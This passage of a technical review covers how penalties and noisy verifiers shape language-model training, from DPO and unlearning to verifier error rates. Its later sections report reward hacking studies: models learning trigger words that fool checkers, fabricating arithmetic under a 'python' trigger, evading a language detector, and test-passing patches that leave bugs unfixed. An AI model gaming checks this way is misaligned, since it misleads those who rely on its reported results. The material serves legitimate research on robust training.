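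Ren shows how the squeezing effect builds up in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap between their log-probabilities, measured relative to the model's starting point. Many developers use stored pairs, and the model becomes less likely to produce the rejected answers as training proceeds, which makes the squeezing worse. In Ren's experiments, the probabilities of preferred, rejected and unrelated answers all eventually fell, while the model became increasingly confident in whichever token it already ranked first. This can make a model repeat the same phrases.

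Before DPO begins, Ren's remedy trains the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, as if both were good. The rejected answers are then no longer rare when DPO penalizes them, which reduces the squeezing. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a normally trained model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

### A penalty that fades

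A developer who wants a model to forget something cannot wait for the model to produce it, so must use stored text. The simplest approach is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the stored text less likely at each step. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this regularly ends in what they call catastrophic collapse. The model briefly gets closer to forgetting the right material, then loses its general abilities and produces gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the model drifting from its starting point at a steady rate, because each step can change its outputs by the same amount however much it has already forgotten.

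Their alternative takes the DPO formula and drops the preferred answer, leaving the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here π_ref is the model before unlearning and β is a positive constant. Writing ρ for the ratio of the new probability to the old one, differentiation gives the same update as gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

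$$w = \frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}$$

Both ρ and the weight start at 1. With β = 1, the weight drops to 0.18 when the stored text is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely, so the penalty fades as it takes effect. With a smaller β, the weight falls more slowly, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent.

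On TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of 200 invented authors and remember the rest, earlier methods already struggled when removing 10% of the authors. Negative preference optimisation, combined with ordinary training on the material to be kept, gave reasonable results even at 50%. The ordinary training matters because the method's fading penalty limits the damage but doesn't teach the model what to preserve.

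*Simplicity Prevails* identifies two weaknesses in comparing the model with its old version. Some passages are harder to forget than others, and the comparison can distribute the effort badly between them. The brake also does little early in training, which follows from the formula because ρ starts at 1 for every passage, so all of them initially receive the full push.

The push from a penalty fades differently under other loss functions. In *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, Tuan and Wang (2024) compared DPO with two alternatives. One is unlikelihood training, which raises log(1 − π) for a bad token. Its push fades as the token becomes rare but can become enormous when the model is nearly certain of the token. Tuan and Wang think this is one reason unlikelihood training easily breaks a model's language. The other, ExMATE, penalises a probability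 instead of its logarithm. This restores the factor of π from Zhu and colleagues' formula, so the push stays bounded and still fades. DPO's push fades too, but DPO uses one weight for the whole pair, so once the bad answer is sufficiently unlikely, it also stops raising the probability of the good one.

### When a penalty lowers good answers

In the three-token example, each logit could change independently, so raising A's logit and lowering B's by the same amount in response to a preference pair always increased A's probability. In a real network, all the outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update aimed at one answer also affects others that the network represents similarly. The gap between a good and a bad answer can then widen while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

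In a simplified experiment with a single prompt and one-word answers, training the small model OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" could lower the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, on average over ten runs. Some of the lost probability went to "Yes". This happens because DPO pushes the model along the difference between the vectors it uses to represent "No" and "Never". Their shared negative meaning largely cancels out, and what remains may point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

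Penalizing a rejected response can also make the preferred response less likely, which can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, with a preferred and a rejected response for each request. The model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both responses in a pair were often refusals, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other and made compliance more likely. The researchers developed a score for how similarly a model represents the two responses and removed the pairs with the highest scores. This prevented the drop more effectively than adding ordinary training on the preferred responses.

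Learning from the model's own samples reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines it in GRPO. For each mathematics problem, the researchers took a fresh copy of a small model, updated it once on eight attempts, and measured how much more likely the correct attempts had become. For some problems the correct attempts were barely more likely, and for others they were less likely. When the researchers repeated the update without the penalties, many of the gains were several times larger.

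The worst cases involved near misses, such as one attempt that was almost entirely correct and another that had the right answer in the wrong format. GRPO also penalises the steps that a failed attempt shares with the successful ones. Deng and colleagues prove, using a simplified model of the network, that the harm grows as the internal representations of the right and wrong attempts become more similar.

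A model trained only on its successes, without penalties, scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO, even though its correct answers had gained more probability at each step. For some problems, the penalties had helped the correct answers. Deng and colleagues weakened the penalties only on the tokens that did the most harm to correct attempts in the same group, instead of removing them all. This improved average results on models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

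### What keeps penalty-only learning stable

If penalties alone can wreck a model, something has to hold the rest of its behaviour in place. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive what that should be. Their method maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log \pi] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log \pi] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

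The first term raises the probability of accepted outputs, and the second lowers the probability of rejected ones. The third is a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref. The model learns only from acceptances when α is 1 and only from rejections when α is 0.

The KL term comes from the derivation, which starts with an ideal policy that keeps the reference policy's preferences but weights each output by its chance of success. Writing that chance as 1 minus the chance of failure splits the target into two parts. The "1" becomes the KL term, which keeps the learner close to the reference policy, and the chance of failure becomes the penalty. A learner with only rejections therefore needs the KL term to aim at the same target as a learner with only acceptances.

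The three-token example shows how large β must be. Suppose the reference probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A is always rejected. With α = 0, the total coefficient on the logarithm of A's probability is 0.5β − 1. If β is below 2, this coefficient is negative, so the objective keeps improving as A becomes less likely, and training never stops lowering A's probability. If β is exactly 2, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This policy removes A but keeps B 1.5 times as likely as C, as in the reference policy, whereas ten plain penalties had raised that ratio to 2.3. If β is 4, the best probabilities are about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so A's probability falls less.

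The experiments supported this. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure stand or run, learning from rejections alone worked well with a large enough β but could quickly collapse without the KL term. Learning from acceptances alone was insensitive to β. The results were similar when the researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on feedback from a reward model. Gemma learned fastest from both kinds of feedback together, but it also began exploiting flaws in the reward model soonest, and its results on an independent comparison fell partway through training.

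The paper's clearest evidence for the value of rejections comes from a robot that had to learn to stack objects from recorded attempts, many of them bad.

| What the robot learned from | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Copying all recorded behaviour | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Copying, plus accepted actions | 26 |
| Copying, plus rejected actions | 77 |
| Copying, plus accepted and rejected actions | 93 |

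Copying gave the model a baseline behavior, and rejections removed the mistakes from it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they put few good examples in the dataset to make this effect strong. With plenty of good examples, training on acceptances would probably have worked much better.

### What replaces the penalised output

An anchor keeps penalties from destroying abilities a model already has, but it cannot add ones the model lacks. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A reward identifies the correct answer, whereas a penalty rules out only one of the thousand candidates, and the model still chooses among the rest according to its existing preferences. Penalties worked for Zhu and colleagues because their models already assigned substantial probability to good answers.

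*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) offers further evidence that wrong answers mostly bring out existing knowledge. Hamdan and Yuret trained one copy of the model Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer a new question, they chose the option to which the first copy gave a much higher probability than the second did. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, and adding the second copy raised it to 81%. Most of that second gain came within the first few hundred wrong answers, and doubling their number from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model had already learned the correct answers but had not separated them from plausible alternatives, since so few wrong answers could hardly have taught it the science.

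Near misses were the most useful wrong answers in this experiment, although they did the most damage in the work of Razin and Deng. The results probably differ because Hamdan and Yuret trained a separate copy of the model on the wrong answers, so learning them could not disturb the copy trained on correct ones. However, their method can only score answers it is given, and they tested it only on multiple-choice questions. A model that writes its own answers has no such list, and if it gives the right answer almost no probability, a penalty mostly moves it from one wrong answer to another.

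## Random errors in rewards and in penalties

The comparison of rewards and penalties has so far taken the verdicts themselves as correct. Let ρ⁺ be the false-reward rate, the chance that a verifier approves a bad output, and ρ⁻ the false-penalty rate, the chance that it rejects a good one. If the errors are random, one number captures their effect on the average update:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

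J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that approves good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for one that approves bad outputs more often than good ones.

### Why the average signal shrinks by J

Let an approval score 1 and a rejection 0. A good output then scores 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a bad one scores ρ⁺, so the gap between them is J, where a perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. If a share c of the policy's outputs is good, the average score over all outputs is

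$$c(1-\rho^-) + (1-c)\rho^+ = \rho^+ + Jc$$

This average is the baseline. Subtracting it gives the average advantage of each kind of output:

$$\text{good: } (1-\rho^-) - (\rho^+ + Jc) = J(1-c), \qquad \text{bad: } \rho^+ - (\rho^+ + Jc) = -Jc$$

With a perfect verifier, the two values would be 1 − c and −c, so the errors multiply both by J. Only the sum of the two error rates matters, so a verifier that wrongly approves 20% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones gives the same average update as one with the two rates swapped.

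Its rewards can still be more or less trustworthy than its penalties. The table applies these rates, 0.2 and 0.1, to 100 answers from a weak model and 100 from a strong one.

| | Weak model, 10 correct | Strong model, 90 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rewarded | 9 | 81 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong answers penalised | 72 | 8 |
| Correct answers penalised | 1 | 9 |
| False rewards | 18 of 27 | 2 of 83 |
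| False penalties | 1 of 73 | 9 of 17 |

The same verifier, with J = 0.7, judges both models. For the weak model, two thirds of the rewards are wrong and almost every penalty is right. For the strong model, nearly all the rewards are right and more than half of the penalties are wrong. Rewards and penalties are equally reliable when about 57 of the 100 answers are correct, and one in seven of each is then wrong.

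The weak model can still learn when most of its rewards are false, because a correct answer is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. Of its 10 correct answers, 9 are rewarded, compared with 18 of its 90 wrong answers. The average advantage is +0.63 for a correct answer and −0.07 for a wrong one, so the average update still favours correct answers.

### What the standard deviation adds

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and verifier errors change that too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the errors multiply the average update by

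$$J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation that correct verdicts would have and σ̃ is that of the actual verdicts. Swapping the two error rates leaves J alone but can change σ̃. The table shows how much of the error-free update survives when groups are large.

| Share of correct answers | False rewards 0.2, false penalties 0.1 | False rewards 0.1, false penalties 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
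| 10% | 47% | 56% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 56% | 47% |

The standard deviation is largest when the verifier approves half of the attempts. If few answers are correct, false rewards move the approval rate towards a half, which raises the standard deviation and shrinks every advantage, since each is divided by it. False penalties do the same if most answers are correct. The formula therefore predicts that false rewards do more damage to a weak model and false penalties to a strong one.

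### Slower learning or a different outcome

*Rate or Fate?* uses J to work out when random errors merely slow training and when they reverse it. Its simplest model has a policy that can produce only two outputs, one good and one bad. If c is the probability of the good one and η the step size, GRPO changes c at the rate

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,[c(1-c)]^2$$

The fraction J/σ̃ is the gap between the average advantages of the two outputs. One factor of c(1 − c) comes from averaging the update over both outputs, and the other from converting a change in the logit into a change in probability.

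Every factor on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, the policy eventually converges on the good output, and errors in the verdicts only slow it down. At J = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps as it would with error-free verdicts. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, it converges on the bad output.

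The experiments used the 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs. The researchers flipped the test suites' verdicts at chosen rates, trained for 1,410 steps and averaged five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

| J | False-reward rate | False-penalty rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
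| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. With the rates from the 100-answer example, the model gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 when the verdicts were correct. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

A KL penalty would probably have kept them from catching up. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and the policy settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. Errors weaken only the push, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this lowers the final accuracy in their model of GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* also finds that the balance point depends on J, but its experiments used no KL penalty.

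### Which error costs more

At J = 0.3, the run with false rewards scored 1.4 points lower than the run with false penalties. The standard deviation may explain the difference. If the model solved every problem 12.8% of the time, then by the formula, 52% of the error-free update would remain with only false penalties and 23% with only false rewards. In groups of eight, as in the experiment, these figures move closer together, to about 33% and 27%, because most groups with so many false penalties contain no rewards.

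*Rate or Fate?* gives another explanation for the experimental result, but it doesn't work. Its mathematical model predicts that, late in training, the share of bad outputs falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false penalties, and only 1/t if there are some. The paper presents this as support for the result, but by this prediction the run with only false rewards should have done better, and it did worse. The prediction also applies to problems that the trained model has nearly mastered, and the model in the experiment was far from that.

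Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that false penalties lowered accuracy faster than false rewards. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with each error rate set between 0 and 0.5 and with 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem.

Their own fitted equations give more mixed results. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a false-penalty rate of 0.5 alone leaves accuracy 2.3 points lower than a false-reward rate of 0.5 alone. For the weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model, false rewards are worse by 4.4 points. The standard deviation would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because each setting had a single run and the equation for the larger model implies that moderate errors of either kind are better than none.

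Mitsuhashi and colleagues also tested whether more computation makes up for a bad verifier. Extra attempts helped at every error rate but did not close the gap to a perfect verifier given the same number of attempts. With both error rates at 0.3, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per problem than with four attempts and a perfect verifier.

A third group, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), found that neither false rewards nor false penalties were consistently more harmful. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, they trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with 25 combinations of the two error rates. When one rate was 0.05 and the other 0.5, the model's best score was 0.878 with false rewards more common and 0.896 with false penalties more common. When the rates were 0.15 and 0.5, the best score was 0.886 with false rewards more common and 0.860 with false penalties more common.

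Plesner and colleagues explain that their design could not have revealed a preference. They made two random decisions for each group of attempts. One, with probability ρ⁻, turned every passed test in the group into a fail, and the other, with probability ρ⁺, turned every fail into a pass. The two decisions have three possible effects on the group's advantages:

- If neither happens, the advantages are correct. The probability is (1 − ρ⁺)(1 − ρ⁻).
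- If both happen, every advantage changes sign. The probability is ρ⁺ρ⁻.
- If only one happens, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The probability is ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ − 2ρ⁺ρ⁻.

For rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.02 and 0.26. The average advantage is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 times the correct one, which is J again. Swapping the rates changes none of these probabilities, and nearly every combination was run only once, so the differences between swapped runs were presumably due to chance. The researchers never corrupted a small penalty for answers without a code block, but this barely alters the result. Gupta and Joshi cite the work as advice to put precision first, that is, to make sure that approvals are right, but the researchers say that their comparison cannot support such a rule.

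None of the three studies settles which kind of error does more harm. The best-supported view is that it depends on how often the model already succeeds, and that view comes mainly from the algebra.

### How much error a model can tolerate

In their main experiments, Plesner and colleagues flipped all the verdicts in a group together. The table shows the average score (roughly the share of tests passed) late in training.

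| Groups flipped | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.890 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The loss at 20% is well within the variation between runs, but that variation is also consistent with a loss of almost three points. Flipping whole groups is a mild error, however. It leaves the comparison between attempts in each group either intact or exactly reversed, and the correct comparisons outweigh the reversed ones on average as long as fewer than half of the groups are flipped. When the researchers instead flipped the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 when they flipped 10% of groups. Individual flips scramble the ranking within a group and change its standard deviation.

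Models differ widely in how many wrong rewards they can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a fixed share of mathematics questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

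Earlier training in the subject may account for some of the difference. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced a share of the answer keys with wrong answers. A Llama model trained on mathematics got worse on new problems once half the keys were wrong, and so did a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles, which its earlier training had hardly covered. The Llama model earned almost the same training reward whatever the share of wrong keys, which suggests that it was memorising them. A wrong key approves the same wrong answer every time, so it is not quite a random error. Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama base model, one without instruction training, on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. After that, it could learn from noisy rewards.

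Qwen models are not always more robust to these errors than other models. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several models on competition mathematics with a false-reward rate of 0.3 and a false-penalty rate of 0.4. Qwen3-4B scored 24.9%, compared with 52.2% when trained on correct verdicts, while Llama-3.2-3B's score barely fell. The researchers' setup may have exaggerated some of the losses because it left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping raised the score under noisy verdicts by about six points in a short test.

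Some models improve even when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, and another is that the test questions had leaked into its earlier training data. Either way, a rise in accuracy does not prove that the verdicts were informative.

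### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can restore the average signal. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict r̃ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

If the verifier approves bad outputs at a rate of 0.2 and rejects good ones at a rate of 0.1, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an approval and −0.29 for a rejection. A good output then scores (0.9 × 1.14) − (0.1 × 0.29), or 1 on average, and a bad one scores (0.2 × 1.14) − (0.8 × 0.29), or 0 on average. A perfect verifier would give the same scores. The individual verdicts are no more accurate than before, and each of the weak model's 18 false rewards is now worth 1.14 instead of 1.

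Under ordinary GRPO this correction has no effect, because it only shifts and rescales the scores, and the normalisation cancels both changes. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with correct verdicts. If they drop the division and use one pair of rates for every question, the corrected advantage is the uncorrected one divided by J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which may explain much of the benefit, but it amplifies wrong verdicts as much as right ones.

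To estimate a reward model's error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the model's mistakes. One reward model for mathematics approved 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 39% of the correct ones. The number of examples needed grows with 1/J². By their formula, estimating J to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 450 correct and 450 wrong answers when J is 0.7, and about 5,500 of each when J is 0.2.

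With that reward model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. Most other gains were smaller, and some may be due to chance. In one comparison under GRPO, the researchers applied the correction but kept the usual normalisation. According to their algebra, this should have changed nothing, but the score fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. The full correction raised it to 79.1%, a gain of 2.6 points, which is smaller than the unexplained drop of 3.7 points.

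In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of adjustment a backward correction and propose a forward correction that needs only the false-penalty rate, ρ⁻. The forward correction gives each approval a weight of ρ⁻ and each rejection a weight of −(1 − ρ⁻), so that the average push on good outputs is zero. With a false-penalty rate of 0.1 and a false-reward rate of 0.2, a correct answer averages (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0, and a wrong answer averages (0.2 × 0.1) − (0.8 × 0.9) = −0.7, or −J. The model then learns, on average, only from penalties on wrong answers. The developer doesn't need to know the false-reward rate because it affects the size of the push but not its direction.

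Cai and colleagues estimate the false-penalty rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. They report that, with added false penalties that depended on an answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. The corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points when the errors came from real verifiers.

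Both corrections assume that the error rates measured on some answers apply to the rest. El Mansouri and colleagues measured error rates on answers they had altered by hand, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Zhu and Kang in which the wrong answer keys came from the model's own errors. The forward correction failed in that test even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the answer keys helped. Neither correction has so far been tested on errors that a policy can learn to trigger, which can become more frequent during training.

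## Errors a learner can exploit, and checks that only detect failure

The formulas for random errors treat the false-reward and false-penalty rates as fixed. But if an error depends on a feature that the model can add or drop, training changes how often the error occurs. Repeatable false rewards tend to become more common and repeatable false penalties rarer.

Suppose a model solves 20% of arithmetic problems and starts 5% of both its right and its wrong answers with "Certainly". A faulty verifier also approves any answer that contains that word. The average score is then (0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.2) = 0.24. A wrong answer with the word scores 1, so its advantage before normalisation is +0.76, the same as a correct answer's. A wrong answer without the word gets −0.24. Training therefore makes the word more common, which raises the false-reward rate from 5%. Once every answer contains the word,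 every answer scores 1, so all the advantages are zero and the model stops learning.

Suppose instead that the verifier rejects any answer with a harmless feature, such as a particular way of typesetting formulas, and that 90% of the model's answers have it. Only 2% of answers are both correct and free of the feature. Those get +0.98 and all the others get −0.02. Rewards are rare at first, so learning starts slowly, but every rewarded answer is correct. As the model drops the feature, the false-penalty rate falls from 90% towards zero, so the verdicts become accurate.

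When a checker wrongly penalizes a feature, the model learns to drop it. This hardly matters if the feature is a typesetting habit, but the model can also lose something useful. For example, if a checker fails to find the final number whenever an answer also states its assumptions, the model learns to stop stating them, and its score goes up as it does so.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

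Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added both kinds of error to an otherwise perfect verifier. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four attempts at each problem. They chose a difficulty at which both models started near 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with correct verdicts.

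They describe four outcomes:

- Ideal: the verifier makes almost no errors, and accuracy rises as it should.
- Delay: accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the ideal level.
- Plateau: accuracy rises and then stalls well below the ideal level.
- Collapse: accuracy eventually falls, in some cases almost to zero.

The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems, in per cent.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
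|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random false rewards, rate 0.5 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random false penalties, rate 0.5 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Approves answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
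| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and repeatable false penalties mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished 9 to 14 points short in two of those runs. Repeatable false rewards did far more damage. When the verifier approved approximate answers, the false-reward rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50, after which almost every attempt scored 1. The plateaus may also reflect less learning than they appear to, because the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its answers less randomly.

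The same patterns appeared in repeat runs with three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model did worse with the approximate checker. Its accuracy fell during training unless the accepted margin was as small as 0.01%, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers and training gave little reward for improving them.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Its false-penalty rate began near 100%, yet accuracy rose after a long delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both count as recoveries because accuracy was measured only by the numerical answer, but an English-speaking user would have lost a readable explanation. A model cannot avoid some false penalties by changing how it answers.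 For example, if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the model cannot learn anything from that subject.

### Why one word was worse than another

Both trigger words guaranteed a reward, but the model used them differently. It put "Certainly" at the start of its answer and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the output. For the example above, it answered −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637. Each reward for "python" also reinforced the made-up arithmetic, so the model unlearned how to do the actual calculation.

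Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, C:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of outputs that contain the trigger, and each a is the advantage one of those outputs would have if the verdicts were correct. A positive C means that answers containing the trigger are better than average. In the earlier group of eight, the two correct attempts have advantages of +1.73 each and the six wrong ones have −0.58 each. If the trigger appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one, C is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3, or +0.96. If it appears only in wrong attempts, C is −0.58.

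To test the idea, they used about 60 three-token phrases as triggers, one per training run. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers. Four examples show the range of results.

| Phrase that always earned approval | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
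| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions and never gave an answer. Rarer phrases with a negative value tended to disappear, because correct answers also earned rewards and seldom contained them. Phrases with a positive value spread along with the correct answers that contained them, and accuracy levelled off. The pattern was less consistent for single words, so the researchers switched to phrases.

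The initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to the result, and a verifier with a very low false-reward rate at the start could still cause a total collapse. In one experiment, the researchers took the checker that approved approximate answers and removed half of its accepted range, leaving only values above the correct one or only values below it. This checker approved fewer wrong answers at the start, but accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the correct value is the safest target when there is a margin on both sides, but with a margin on only one side it lies at the edge of the range, so aiming further into the range is safer.

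A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When "python" earned false approval 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word at all. An invented answer then earns about 0.5 on average, so honest arithmetic earns more once the model is right more than half the time, whereas it can never earn more if the word always works.

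When the perfect verifier was also used on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier therefore still approved everything, and the model learned only from the perfect one.

### Which way real verifiers err

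False rewards are more dangerous than false penalties in these experiments, so it matters which of the two a real verifier tends to produce. Gupta and Joshi compiled measurements from their 58 studies and found that this depends on what the verifier checks and who built it.

When programs that compare an answer with an answer key make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of their approvals are right, but on average they approve only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they approve only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the checker had usually mishandled language, formatting or notation. These errors do modest harm in training. In one comparison, correcting them raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. However, one checker wrongly accepts answers that are off by one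 whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

Unit tests err mostly by passing incorrect code. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, by a factor of 80, measured pass rates fell by up to 29%. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. He asked language models to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One patch set the required variables only for the file names that appeared in the test.

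Those figures show what a determined attacker can find, and ordinary training data contains fewer false passes. Rajan examined 873 patches that had been used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, and that its developers had kept because they passed the tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on an input that the bug report described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, though no person checked the labels.

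Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult tasks from the same benchmark, at least 59.4% of which had tests that did this. When he had a language model write extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of them rejected the reference fix. *VerifierBench* (2026), which measures how well language models write checkers for other agents' work, found that 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every attempt at their task. In group-relative training, such a checker gives all attempts the same score, so it wastes computation but does not teach the model anything wrong.

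Language models used as judges tend towards approval. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard mathematics test, a judge approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker approved no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. The formula for random errors gives a J of about 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the checker, so the errors of both should only slow training.

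But a model can learn to trigger a judge's errors. Llama-3-70B approved responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Some learned verifiers instead err toward rejection, including the reward model for mathematics described earlier, which rejected many correct answers but approved few wrong ones.

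### Leaky tests that did little harm

Unit tests often accept wrong programs, so models trained on them might be expected to collapse regularly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this with errors that nobody had planted. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy received rewards from the original test suite, which had about three tests per task, and the other from a much larger suite, which added about 105 tests per task. Each version trained for 400 steps on each of five random seeds.

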